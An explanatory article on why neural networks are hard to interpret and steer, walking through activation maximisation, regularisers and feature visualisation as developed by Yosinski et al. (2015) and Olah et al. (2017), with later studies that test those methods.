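# Why neural networks are hard to interpret and to steer, from the feature visualisations of Yosinski and Olah onward

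## What it means to interpret and to steer a neural network

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable constants. An automatic procedure called training sets those constants from examples, and trained networks now classify photographs, transcribe speech and write text. Interpretability research studies which properties of an input each internal part of a network responds to, and how the parts combine to give the output. Steering a network means getting it to produce a chosen output. Both are difficult, largely because nobody decided what the internal parts should do.

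### An image classifier, part by part

A convenient example is the image classifier used in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2015). It is nearly a copy of AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012, and it sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, such as "gorilla", "Egyptian cat" and "computer keyboard". The input is a photograph of 227 by 227 pixels with three colour values each, or 154,587 numbers. The output is 1,000 numbers, one for each class. Eight layers turn the input into the output, each computing a new set of numbers from the previous set.

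Each layer is made up of units. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a constant, called a weight, and adds up the products. It then passes the sum z through a non-linear function, most often max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the unit's activation for that photograph. Without the non-linear function, eight layers could compute no more than a single layer of weighted sums can.

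In the first five layers, each unit takes input from only a small patch of the layer below. Many units share the same weights and apply them at different positions, because a pattern can appear anywhere in a photograph. Such a group of units is called a channel, and it acts as one detector applied across the whole image. The fifth layer has 256 channels, each with a 13 by 13 grid of activations, so a single photograph produces 43,264 activations in that layer.

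The eighth layer has one unit per class, and each unit's raw score is the logit for its class. The last step, softmax, turns logits into probabilities: P(c) = exp(S_c) / Σ exp(S_k), where S_c is the logit of class c and the sum runs over all classes. In an invented example with only three classes, a photograph of a white dog yields logits of 5 for "Samoyed", 3 for "white wolf" and 1 for "Arctic fox". The probability of "Samoyed" is 0.87. If the wolf's logit falls to 1, that probability rises to 0.96, even though the Samoyed's logit has not changed.

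Training sets the weights, which LeCun, Bengio and Hinton (2015) compare to knobs. The training program runs the network on a few labelled photographs and computes a single number, the error, which measures how far the network's scores are from the desired ones. It then works out, for each weight, how much the error would rise or fall if that weight alone grew by a tiny amount. The list of these rates is the gradient. The program moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, then repeats the process with new photographs until the average error stops falling. Backpropagation makes this practical by applying the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the output back towards the input, which gives millions of rates in one pass.

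No step of this process specifies a detector for edges, eyes or fur. As LeCun and colleagues stress, engineers do not design the layers of features in such a network. The features typically run from edges in the first layer, through arrangements of edges, to parts of objects. Some match none of the labels. Yosinski and colleagues found a channel in the fifth layer of their classifier that responds to human and animal faces, and others that respond to text, though none of the 1,000 classes is "face" or "text". They suggest that faces and text provide partial information that helps the network choose a class later.

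A language model has the same parts but a different input and output. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary, and turns each token into a list of numbers for the layers to transform. The last layer gives a logit for every token in the vocabulary, softmax converts these into probabilities for the next token, and the program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the network again. *Deep Learning for AI* (Bengio, LeCun and Hinton, 2021) describes the training task as predicting missing words from a discrete set of possibilities. Because tokens are discrete, "cat" cannot be changed slightly towards "dog" in the way a pixel can be made slightly brighter, so methods that make small changes to an image have to be adapted for text.

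### Why full access does not settle the matter

Anyone with the classifier's file can print every weight and record every activation. Yosinski and colleagues nevertheless repeat the common description of networks as "black boxes", which they attribute to the large number of interacting, non-linear parts and to the networks' size. AlexNet, for example, has 60 million trained parameters.

Ordinary software is usually easier to interpret than a neural network. *Key Concepts in AI Safety* (Rudner and Toner, 2021) gives the example of a simplified autopilot built from if-then rules, one of which lifts the aircraft's nose when it drops. After an odd manoeuvre, an engineer can trace which rule triggered which, and each rule was written for a purpose. Some trained models also have parts with a clear meaning. A linear model that predicts salary from age and years of schooling has two main parameters,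 one for each of those quantities.

A weight in the fifth layer of the classifier has no such tie. It multiplies the activation of a unit in the fourth layer, and what that activation stands for depends on all the weights beneath it. The weight's effect also changes from one photograph to the next. If the sum in the unit it feeds is well below zero for a given image, a small change to the weight has no effect, because that unit's activation stays at zero. These interactions are a greater obstacle than the network's size, though size makes them worse. Rudner and Toner object to the term "black box" because the arithmetic is fully visible, while the link between millions of numbers and concepts such as "cat" is missing.

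Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code can define a network that learns to recognise objects. Students understand those lines, but nobody can explain how the trained network tells a cat from a dog, beyond pointing to its weights and elementary operations. They conclude that, for now, the rules by which a network learns are easier to understand than the trained network. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) argues more hopefully that there should be some description of how a network works that is shorter than a list of all its weights and activations, though it might not satisfy anyone. The papers disagree about whether such a description can be found, and only attempts to find one can settle the question.

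Attempts to interpret a neural network rarely start from its weights alone. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) notes that the main methods for interpreting networks need activations from a running network, access to its internal states, or both. The paper describes reading weights alone as closer to reading a program than to observing a computation.

### Interpreting and steering as separate problems

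*Toward Transparent AI* (Räuker, Ho and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 300 works, defines an interpretability method as any process that characterises a system's computations in terms people can understand. For the parts inside a network, this means predicting and explaining what they respond to, and a typical claim is "this channel responds to faces". A property that a network represents, such as the presence of a face, is called a feature.

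The part of a network being interpreted can be a single unit or a combination of units. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a layer's activations geometrically. If a layer has 256 units, any set of activations is a point in a 256-dimensional space, with one axis per unit. A weighted combination of units is a direction in that space, and a direction may match a human concept even when no single unit does. Units that respond strongly to several unrelated things are called polysemantic. One proposed cause is superposition, in which a network uses overlapping directions to represent more features than it has units.

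Attribution, another kind of interpretation, estimates how much each pixel, unit or feature contributed to a particular output, such as the logit for "Samoyed" on one photograph.

Steering a network requires a change that produces the chosen output, but not a description of any of the network's parts. A person can make that change in three places.

- **The input.** The weights stay as they are and the photograph or the text changes. Earlier experiments that Yosinski and colleagues cite made networks misclassify photographs by means of changes too small for a person to notice.
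- **The activations.** The input and the weights stay as they are, and somebody alters the numbers inside the network while it runs. Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic, the AI company he co-founded. Its researchers amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge inside a language model, and the model brought up the bridge even in unrelated conversations.
- **The weights.** Further training on new examples, or a direct edit, changes the function itself, and the change then applies to every later input.

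In all three places, the network can produce the chosen output for the wrong reason. Rudner and Toner discuss an image classifier that recognises a sailboat partly by the ocean around it. The label is correct and the training has worked as measured, but the classifier is to some extent detecting the sea instead of the boat. Training can succeed this way because the error function measures only the network's output, not how the network reaches it.

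Solving one of the two problems does not necessarily solve the other. An optimiser can find an input that drives a logit very high without anyone knowing why the input works. A correct description of a unit may not help anyone control the output, because other units carry the same information and removing the unit barely changes the output.

### One procedure, two gradients

Training changes a network's weights to lower an error, and the same mathematics can change the input to raise an activation. A unit in the first layer computes a sum z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, where the w's are weights and the x's are pixel values. If the weight w₁ grows by a tiny amount, z grows by x₁ times that amount. If the pixel x₁ grows instead, z grows by w₁ times that amount. Backpropagation can compute either kind of rate through all the layers.

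Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used this to draw what a classifier associates with a class. They held the weights fixed, started from an image of zeros, and changed it by gradient steps to maximise S_c(I) − λ‖I‖². Here I is the image, S_c(I) is the logit of the chosen class, and λ sets the strength of a penalty on large pixel values. The penalty is a regulariser, which is anything that keeps the image closer to natural ones.

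They maximised the logit rather than the softmax probability because, as in the Samoyed arithmetic above, an optimiser can raise a probability just by lowering the logits of rival classes, and the resulting image need not look any more like the target class. When they tried maximising the probability, the pictures were less striking.

The target can also be a unit deep inside the network. If a(x) is its activation for the image x, each step replaces x with x + η ∂a/∂x, where ∂a/∂x is the gradient with respect to the pixels and η sets the step size. This method is called activation maximisation, and Yosinski and colleagues trace it to 2009 work by Erhan and colleagues. The resulting image is a feature visualisation, a picture of something the unit responds to strongly.

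Without a good regulariser, the picture is usually a collection of what Yosinski and colleagues call "hacks": extreme pixel values, fine repetitive patterns, and copies of a motif with no overall structure. It succeeds as steering because the activation is high, but fails as interpretation because a person looking at it learns almost nothing about what the unit does on photographs.

### Three questions to ask of a study

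Räuker and colleagues complain that researchers in this field often mistake hypotheses for conclusions. Their criticisms suggest three checks.

1. Does the description predict what the network does on new inputs?
2. Does changing the described part change the output as expected?
3. Did the researchers select the examples they show?

Prediction matters because plausible descriptions are easy to find. In an example from Olah and colleagues, one optimised image for a unit showed eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. Further images for the same unit had no eyes, and one curved upwards, so fur texture was a better guess. Photographs that activate the unit were broadly consistent with this, and they included a spoon whose colour and texture resembled dog fur, which the first description would not have predicted. Even a description that passes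 such a test can be trusted only for the kind of input on which it was tested.

A unit may respond reliably to dogs even though later layers make no use of it, and recording its responses will not reveal this. Researchers can test whether the network uses the unit by ablating it, which means switching it off. If the unit is the network's detector for dogs, ablation should make the network worse at classifying dogs but have little effect on most other classes. If many classes suffer, the experiment shows only that the unit does something important. A null result is harder to interpret because, as Räuker and colleagues point out, some units are redundant, and the effect of disturbing one unit can depend on which others are disturbed with it.

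Selection is the least technical of the three and perhaps the easiest to overlook, since a page of striking pictures looks like evidence about the whole network. Räuker and colleagues call cherry-picking "harmful and pervasive" and ask for tests on parts chosen at random, or chosen to make the method fail. Selection does less damage when researchers disclose it. Yosinski and colleagues state in a caption that they hand-picked the images in their overview of the layers, and their supplement shows one image for every channel of the five convolutional layers, so readers can judge the ordinary cases. Olah and colleagues also label the random directions they display as hand-picked for interpretability. Those pictures show that some random directions look meaningful, but they don't show how many do.

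## Yosinski et al. (2015) on watching a network and drawing what its units prefer

Yosinski and colleagues released two free programs along with their classifier. One displays the activations of every layer while a camera films whatever a user holds up to it. The other takes any unit and draws an image that activates it strongly. The researchers recommend using both at once because, in their experience, people learn more about a unit from several views than from any single one.

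### Watching activations live

The live program runs the network on each video frame, or on a photograph from a file, and plots the activations layer by layer. For the fifth layer (conv5 in the paper), it shows 256 small grey squares, one per channel. Activity in the upper left of a square means that the channel's pattern is in the upper left of the scene. Because the network has a single path from input to output, everything that influences a classification passes through each layer, and even the largest layer fits on one screen.

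When a user selects a channel, the program enlarges its square and shows the nine patches of training images that activate the channel most. Beside them it shows nine synthetic images from the drawing program and deconvolved versions of the same nine patches. Deconvolution, a technique by Zeiler and Fergus, highlights the parts of an image responsible for an activation.

Channel 151 of the fifth layer, conv5_151, is the face detector mentioned earlier. Its nine top patches all show human faces. In the live view, it also fired on a cat's face and on lions' faces in a photograph, and it kept responding as size, pose, lighting and background changed. Many photographs in the network's training set, ImageNet, contain faces.

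Labelling conv5_2 is harder. Its nine top images show dog faces, but on the live screen it also responded to flowers on a blanket. The synthetic images hint at the flowers. None of the nine photographs contains any, so someone who looked only at them would call conv5_2 a dog-face detector.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much a list of top images leaves out. They switched off the channels of ResNet-50, a later image classifier, one at a time and recorded how accuracy and error changed on each of 50,000 test photographs. The 15 photographs that activated a channel most accounted for, on average, 0.258% of its total effect, nearly nine times what they would if all photographs counted equally. Strong activations therefore matter more than weak ones, but even the top tenth of the photographs accounted for only 31% of the effect. One channel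 responded to snow and skiing at high activations and to dog-like animals at lower ones, much like the dogs and flowers of conv5_2. The measure adds up absolute changes, so it counts many tiny effects along with a few decisive ones, but nine photographs are still weak evidence for naming a channel.

The live program also showed an odd difference in stability between layers. On photographs from the web, the network was often right, with a probability near 1 for the correct class. A webcam usually shows a person in a room, and the 1,000 classes leave out most household objects, so no class is correct. Yosinski and colleagues expected low, steady probabilities in this case. The probabilities were low, but they fluctuated, often because of camera noise alone. Softmax could explain part of this, since a small change can reorder logits that lie close together, but the sixth and seventh layers were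 similarly sensitive before any softmax. The detectors in conv5 stayed fairly steady.

These are impressions from watching a screen, and the paper gives no figure for how much each layer varied. If they are right, a person can correctly identify a face detector in the fifth layer, see it respond reliably, and still be unable to predict which class the network will rank first.

### Earlier attempts to draw a unit's preferred input

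Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, had already found collections of photographs unsatisfactory. Somebody who gathers a unit's strongest examples still has to decide how many to keep and what they have in common, and perhaps only a part of each one matters. Their alternative, which they named activation maximisation, was to search among all possible images for

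x* = arg max a(x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ.

Here a(x) is again the unit's activation, and ‖x‖ is the length of x as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values. The constant ρ fixes that length. Without it, the search could raise the activation just by making every pixel value larger. After each gradient step, they rescaled the image to the average length of the training examples.

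A first-layer unit computes a weighted sum of the pixels. Among images of a fixed length, that sum is largest when the image is proportional to the weights, so its preferred image is a copy of the weights and no search is needed. There is no such formula for deeper units, and a search could in principle end at many different local maxima.

Erhan and colleagues tried the method on networks with three hidden layers, trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and on 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. To their surprise, nine random starting images mostly led to roughly the same pattern. They also fed each unit's image to the other units and found that it mainly activated the unit it was made for. With 20-by-20-pixel patches, however, the search no longer settled on one pattern. They suspected that the method had worked so well before because digits and tiny patches are simple.

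Simonyan and colleagues then applied the method to a classifier trained on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using the penalty on large pixel values described earlier. Each of their class images combines several aspects of an object's appearance. Yosinski and colleagues call such images "slightly discernible" and attribute this to weak regularisation.

### The update and its four regularisers

Their own method repeats one update many times:

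x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x)

The part in brackets is the gradient step from the previous section, where a is the activation of the chosen unit and η is the step size. The operator r then makes the result slightly more regular, and the arrow means that this new image replaces x. The program works with differences from the average training image, so a zero in x stands for that pixel's average value, not black. Simonyan and colleagues had subtracted a penalty from the quantity they maximised. Operators allow more kinds of regularisation, because some do not correspond to any penalty.

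There are four versions of r, and the program can combine them. Decay restrains extreme pixels by multiplying every pixel value by 1 − θ, where θ is between 0 and 1. If the gradient raised a pixel by the same amount s at every step, its value would level off at s(1 − θ)/θ, where the increase and the shrinkage balance. That ceiling is 2.3s for θ = 0.3 and 9,999s for θ = 0.0001. The paper's final settings include both values of θ, so decay limits pixels tightly in one setting but barely at all in another.

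Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings, with weights that fall off in a bell curve. This suppresses high frequencies, meaning patterns that switch between light and dark over a pixel or two. Blurring takes more computing time than the other operations, but one wide blur has about the same effect as several narrow ones, so the program can apply it only every few steps.

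After decay and blur, the image is smooth and has few extreme pixel values, but it has no empty areas. Almost every pixel has some gradient, so faint patterns that slightly raise the activation appear in the background. Two clipping operators remove these patterns. Clipping by norm sets a pixel to zero if the square root of the sum of its squared red, green and blue values falls below a chosen percentile.

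Clipping by contribution removes the pixels that matter least to the activation a, whatever their brightness. The exact contribution of pixel j is |a(x) − a(x₋ⱼ)|, where x₋ⱼ is the same image with pixel j set to zero. Computing this would mean running the network once for each of 51,529 pixels, so Yosinski and colleagues treat the network as linear near the current image. Setting a colour value x_c to zero then lowers a by about x_c · ∂a/∂x_c. They add this product over the pixel's three colours and take the absolute value. One backward pass supplies the gradients for all pixels. Clipping by contribution can keep a faint pixel with a steep gradient that clipping by norm would remove.

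### Choosing the settings by eye

Too much regularisation spoils the result. Strong decay makes the optimisation fail, and strong clipping makes the images harder to read. To find strengths that work together, the researchers tried 300 random combinations, looked at the images and kept these four:

| Setting | Decay θ | Blur width | Blur applied | Norm percentile clipped | Contribution percentile clipped |
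|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | every 4 steps | 50 | 0 |
| B | 0.3 | none | never | 20 | 0 |
| C | 0.0001 | 1.0 | every 4 steps | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0.5 | every 4 steps | 0 | 90 |

Each setting uses only two of the four regularisers. For the class "gorilla", setting A gives a sparse set of important regions, B gives fine high-frequency patterns, and C gives smoother, low-frequency shapes. The researchers considered C, which uses neither kind of clipping, the best single setting and used it for every image in their overview of the layers.

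The overview shows edges and corners in early layers, and wheels, eyes, faces and bottles in later ones. It includes several drawings of each channel from different random starts. These drawings vary more in later layers, with a large jump at the sixth. Yosinski and colleagues interpret this variation as a sign that later units respond to the same thing across many changes in its appearance. They acknowledge that they hand-picked these images. The supplement can't confirm their claim because it has only one image per channel, but their website has nine.

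Yosinski et al. also write that one can guess the class from a set of these drawings "in nearly every case". They don't report testing this with other viewers, and for each class other than "gorilla" they selected four interpretable drawings to show.

One result that depends less on taste is that the parts of the beetle drawings fit together over distances of more than 100 pixels. Decay and blur contain no information about beetles, so this arrangement must come from the network's weights. This is evidence against a common view at the time, that a classifier learns only what separates its classes, such as a jaguar's spots, and ignores the rest, such as its four legs. The researchers suggest that classifiers might therefore help to generate realistic images.

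Researchers still choose settings by eye. Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, applied activation maximisation to Stable Diffusion, a network that generates images. They tuned the method on 30 raw channels and on 30 features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to separate mixed activations into simpler features. At each stage they kept the settings that produced better-looking images, because the field has no accepted measure of interpretability. Smoothing the gradient improved the images for raw channels but made those for features worse. This is a reason to be cautious about setting C, which the 2015 overview applies to every layer alike.

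The same study found that regularisation can change what a picture appears to show. For one feature, stronger regularisation turned a muddy texture into a clean cable, which matched the images that activated the feature. The stronger setting was probably better in this case, but the researchers needed those images to tell. They also found that the optimised image for one raw channel reached an activation of 14.3, compared with 3 to 5 in ordinary operation. An optimised image can therefore show what a unit responds to at activations that its usual inputs do not produce.

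### Why the search produces fine noise

High-frequency patterns still fill unregularised images made from newer networks, as *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025) describes. Yosinski and colleagues' hypothesis about the cause starts with the first layer.

Channels in the first layer detect edges and blobs of colour. Some edge detectors respond to broad, gradual changes from light to dark (low frequency), and others to thin, closely spaced stripes (high frequency). Photographs contain more of the broad changes. The five edge detectors with the lowest frequencies had a mean activation of 90, and the five with the highest had 5.4, averaged over a large set of photographs and four separately trained networks.

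Suppose a unit in the second layer combines one detector of each kind, with a weight of 1 on the low-frequency detector. That detector adds 90 to the sum on average, so the high-frequency detector needs a weight of 90/5.4, or about 17, to add as much. Raising the high-frequency detector's activation by 1 then raises the sum about 17 times as much as the same increase in the low-frequency detector's activation. Backpropagation multiplies by the same weights on the way down to the pixels, so the gradient favours fine stripes, and an optimiser that follows it produces too many of them.

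The researchers call this explanation tentative. It assumes that a detector's average activation is a fair summary of its behaviour, which they say held for most units they looked at. It also assumes that training gives the high-frequency detectors larger weights. They infer this from the activations and don't report the weights. Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, found the same gap in activations, which supports the claim about activations but not the one about weights.

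A competing explanation does not depend on learned weights. *Feature Visualization* attributes an important part of the noise to steps that shrink the grid of activations, but says that nobody fully understands the cause. One such step is a convolution with a stride of 2, which applies a detector only at every second position. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives a small example with a detector of 2 by 2 weights, three equal to 1 and one equal to −1. With a stride of 2, copies of the detector tile the image without overlapping, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed output is then 1 at three of every four pixels and −1 at the fourth, in a regular grid, whatever the image contains.

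Max-pooling, another shrinking step, keeps only the largest activation in each small block. The gradient returns to the position that held it, and every other position gets zero. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured the frequencies in the gradient at each layer of ResNet-50 and found that high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend. When they replaced max-pooling with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the block, the result was clearly different.

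The noise in the untrained copy is the most informative of these results. The 2015 hypothesis does not account for it, because the copy's weights are random and cannot have adapted to the frequencies in photographs. The hypothesis could still explain some of the noise in a trained network. Settling this would require measuring second-layer weights directly by frequency, preferably in a network without pooling or strides.

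How one should read a blurred drawing depends on what causes the noise. If it comes from the shrinking steps, blur mostly removes a side effect of the search. If it comes from training, the unit has learned to be sensitive to fine patterns, and blur hides that sensitivity. In both cases the noisy image raises the activation, which is why people can build fooling images from such patterns.

### How local the features are

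Using the two programs, Yosinski and colleagues concluded that some layers are "surprisingly local". In a local code, a single unit corresponds to a single thing, such as text, whereas a distributed code represents each thing as a pattern across many units. They report channels for text, flowers, fruit and faces in the fourth and fifth layers. If the layers generally work this way, interpretation and steering would both be easier, because a person could describe or alter how the network treats faces one channel at a time.

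Yosinski et al. add that not all features match natural parts, and that the network may divide up the world differently from people. They first call the representations "surprisingly local", but by the end of the paper they say "somewhat local" and ask for further study.

The softer wording fits the evidence better. The paper lists examples of channels with a clear meaning but does not count them, so a reader can't tell whether they make up most or only a small part of a layer. One channel it describes, conv5_2, responds to both dogs and flowers. Li and colleagues mention detectors that fire for both wheels and faces, and leave open whether such mixtures help the network or are just imperfect results of training.

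Li and colleagues also tested locality without relying on anyone's reading of pictures. They trained four networks of nearly the same design on the same photographs, starting from different random weights, and all four reached between 58.65% and 58.84% accuracy. For each channel in one network, they then looked for the channel in a second network whose activations correlated with it best. If single channels are the natural parts of a layer, separate training runs should tend to produce the same ones.

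Many channels had no close match in the other network. The share with no partner correlated above 0.5 was 17% in the first layer, 37% in the second, 63% in the third, 92% in the fourth and 75% in the fifth. Some of the unmatched channels were spread over a few channels in the other network. A weighted sum of about five channels, on average, was enough to predict one in the first layer, and two or three were enough in the second. The researchers conclude that the code in those two layers is partly local and partly "slightly distributed".

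Such sums predicted poorly for the third to fifth layers, which include the two where the face and text detectors appeared, even when the sums could use every channel. The researchers draw no conclusion about these layers. The low match rates don't refute the 2015 observation, because a channel without a counterpart may still be a clean detector that only one network learned. But they make it unsafe to assume that a channel found in one network, such as conv5_151, will have a counterpart in another.

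## Olah et al. (2017) on how visualisations are made and what they revealed

Yosinski and colleagues visualised the units of an eight-layer network using settings they had picked by eye. Two years later, in *Feature Visualization*, Olah and colleagues treated each of those settings as a separate decision. They worked on GoogLeNet, a deeper classifier trained on the same ImageNet photographs, and published an image for every channel in an appendix. Making such an image involves deciding what to maximise, which numbers the optimiser should adjust, and how to suppress noise, and each decision affects what the image can show.

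### What to maximise

Let a[x, y, z] be the activation of channel z at position (x, y) in some layer. The article lists five targets:

| Target | Quantity to maximise |
|---|---|
| One unit | a[x, y, z] at a single position |
| One channel | a[x, y, z] over all positions |
| A whole layer | the squares of all activations in the layer |
| A class, before softmax | the logit S_k |
| A class, after softmax | the probability P(k) |

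Most of the article's images maximise a channel's total activation across all positions. Repeating the channel's pattern across the picture increases that total. The repetition therefore comes from the optimisation target and does not show how often the pattern occurs in photographs.

The whole-layer target is known as DeepDream. In *Inceptionism*, Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) started from an ordinary photograph and strengthened whatever a chosen layer already detected in it. The target has this effect because it squares each activation. The derivative of a² is 2a times the derivative of a, so a unit with an activation of 10 has ten times as much influence on the pixels as a unit with an activation of 1. A cloud that faintly resembles a bird activates bird detectors a little, and each step makes it more bird-like, which activates them more strongly. Low layers added strokes and ornaments,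 while high layers added whole animals, because the network was trained mostly on images of animals. The results give a rough idea of how abstract a layer is. They are poor evidence about any single channel, because hundreds of channels contribute at once and the starting photograph influences what appears. Horizons, for instance, tended to fill with towers and pagodas.

Mordvintsev and colleagues also generated images of single classes, and their dumbbells had muscular arms attached. They suggested that the training images may never have shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it. Such a visualisation can reveal that a network labels images correctly for the wrong reason, much like the sailboat classifier that partly detects the sea. The researchers did not test whether the network scores real dumbbells lower when no arm is present.

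For a class, the choice is between the logit and the probability. Suppose three classes have logits of 2, 1 and 0. The first class then has a probability of e²/(e² + e¹ + e⁰) = 0.665. If an optimiser raises its logit to 3, the probability becomes 0.844. If the optimiser leaves that logit at 2 and lowers both rivals by 1, the probability is again 0.844, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Only the first change adds evidence for the class. The gradient has the same two parts:

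∂ log P(c)/∂x = ∂S_c/∂x − Σ P(k) ∂S_k/∂x,

where the sum runs over all classes. The first term adds evidence for class c, and the sum removes evidence for whichever classes are currently probable.

This is the standard explanation for the poor images that come from maximising probabilities, but Olah and colleagues are not sure it is right, because softmax may just be harder to optimise through. They tried an equivalent formula that is usually easier to optimise, and the images were no better than those from the raw probabilities. They prefer to maximise logits because the resulting images looked better.

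Maximising a class's logit has its own weakness, because it does nothing to keep the logits of other classes low. Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025), in *VITAL*, used the 2017 method to make class images for ResNet-50 by maximising logits. When they gave the images back to the same network, it ranked the intended class first for only 21.3% of them. They attribute this to irrelevant features in the images, which raise the scores of other classes. An image can therefore have a high logit for "Samoyed" and an even higher one for another class.

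### From noise to photographs

*Feature Visualization* places methods for finding an image that activates a unit on a scale from no regularisation to very strong regularisation. With no regularisation, the optimiser produces the noise described in the previous section. At the other end of the scale, the researcher looks up the photographs in the dataset that activate the unit most, instead of optimising an image.

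Photographs are realistic, but they show both what activates a unit and whatever happens to appear alongside it. The photographs that most strongly activate a unit that responds to beaks will also be full of grass and branches, and a viewer can't tell from them which part mattered. According to *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), features in the early layers of vision transformers often respond to a single small patch, so a viewer learns very little from the whole photograph. The paper therefore shows only the patches.

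Three families of methods lie between the two ends of the scale. Frequency penalties, such as the blur in the 2015 work, directly weaken fine patterns. A related method, total variation, penalises differences between neighbouring pixels. Both also weaken real edges, which are high-frequency too.

Transformation robustness means shifting, rotating or rescaling the image slightly at random before each step, so that the optimisation favours only patterns that still raise the activation after these changes. Moving one-pixel-wide stripes by one pixel swaps light and dark, so stripes that raise the activation in one position may lower it in the next, and the gains largely cancel. A larger shape, such as an ear, looks almost the same after a one-pixel shift, so it still raises the activation.

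Learned priors, the third family, use a second model trained on real images to restrict the search to realistic ones. They give the most photorealistic results, but it may be unclear which parts of the image came from the network under study and which from the prior.

Weaker regularisers have this problem too, as a calculation by Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, makes clear. Let s(x) be the activation to maximise and R(x) the penalty. The image that maximises s(x) − λR(x) is also the most probable image under a distribution proportional to

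exp(s(x)) · exp(−λR(x)).

The second factor works as an assumption, independent of the network, about which images are likely. The penalty used by Simonyan and colleagues, R(x) = ‖x‖², makes a uniform image the most likely. A total variation penalty makes large flat areas likely. Every optimised image reflects both such an assumption and the network's response.

The mixture is more misleading when the assumption is detailed. Smoothness is unlikely to be mistaken for a discovery about the network, but eyes and fur supplied by a model trained on photographs can be. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, raise this objection to studies that use image generators to find what a brain region prefers. A face in the result may come from the generator's training instead of the region's tuning. Readers therefore need to know more about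 how an optimised image was kept realistic when it looks more realistic.

### Changing the coordinates of the search

A Fourier transform describes an image as a sum of waves, each with a frequency, a strength and a position, and the optimiser can adjust these waves instead of the pixels. It can still produce any image, but it searches through the possible images differently.

To see why, write the image as x = Bu, where u holds the numbers the optimiser changes and B is a fixed matrix that converts them to pixels. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to u is Bᵀ ∂a/∂x. A step of size η along it changes the image by

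η BBᵀ ∂a/∂x,

whereas a step on the pixels themselves changes it by η ∂a/∂x. Choosing B so that the search goes better is called preconditioning.

*Feature Visualization* recommends coordinates that are uncorrelated in real photographs and vary by equal amounts. Pixels are strongly correlated, because a pixel is usually similar to its neighbour. Waves are uncorrelated, provided the similarity between neighbouring pixels is the same everywhere in the image. They need rescaling to vary equally, because photographs contain much more broad than fine variation. If the rescaling gives a fine wave a tenth of the scale of a broad one, a plain gradient step changes the fine wave a hundredth as much for the same gradient. The red, green and blue values of a pixel also tend to rise and fall together, so Olah and colleagues measured this correlation in the training photographs and chose colour coordinates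 that remove it.

They publish the full recipe for their images. The program stores the image as rescaled waves in decorrelated colours. At each of 2,560 steps it converts them to pixels and then

1. pads the image by 16 pixels, to avoid artefacts at the edges;
2. shifts it at random by up to 16 pixels, which is called jitter;
3. scales it by 0.95, 0.975, 1, 1.025 or 1.05;
4. rotates it by a whole number of degrees between −5 and 5;
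5. shifts it again by up to 8 pixels;
6. crops off the padding.

The network then processes the result, and backpropagation computes the gradient with respect to the stored waves. An optimiser called Adam uses this gradient to update the waves, with a learning rate of 0.05. Adam adapts the step size separately for each number it changes.

Unlike a penalty, preconditioning does not change which image scores best, because every image keeps the same activation and every peak stays where it was. Fine stripes can still form if the gradient pushes towards them for long enough. It is therefore an open question whether preconditioning only speeds up the search or also steers it towards different peaks.

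Olah and colleagues report one observation in support of each answer. The images kept improving as they increased the number of steps exponentially, which suggests that ordinary searches are slow and have not converged. Preconditioning also seemed to reduce the noise when every other regulariser was switched off. The two observations are compatible. If nobody runs the search to the end, stopping at 2,560 steps also acts as a regulariser, because fine patterns have not had time to grow. A clean image made this way is therefore not evidence that the unit ignores those patterns.

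They also admit that a fair comparison with pixel coordinates is hard, since each version needs its own settings, and claim only that the new images "seem a lot better". Other researchers seem to agree, since they still use parts of the recipe. *Probing the Probes* (2025) notes that plain optimisation often gives high-frequency artefacts, and uses the recipe's random transformations to visualise directions that stand for concepts such as "boat" and "horse". *SALVE* (2025) combines similar transformations with total variation to visualise features from a sparse autoencoder.

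### Several pictures for one unit

Optimisation usually returns one extreme example, and even a good example can mislead. One case is unit 143 of the layer mixed4a, the supposed dog-head detector from the first section. Olah and colleagues produced the further images that pointed to fur by optimising several images together, with a bonus for differing from one another.

The bonus needs a measure of difference that a shifted copy of the same image can't satisfy. They borrowed one from work on transferring artistic styles. For each image, they computed a table G with one entry for every pair of channels i and j in a layer:

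G_ij = Σ a[x, y, i] · a[x, y, j], summed over all positions (x, y).

An entry in the table is large when the two channels tend to be active in the same places. The sum doesn't record where those places are, so moving a dog from left to right hardly changes the table. The diversity term is minus the sum of the cosine similarities between the tables of every pair of images. The optimiser maximises this term along with the activation.

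The same method produced images of several kinds of ball for a unit in a later layer. For unit 55 of layer mixed4e, it produced images of cats, foxes and car bodies. No description of texture or shape fits all three, and *Feature Visualization* says such cases suggest that single units may not be the right parts to interpret.

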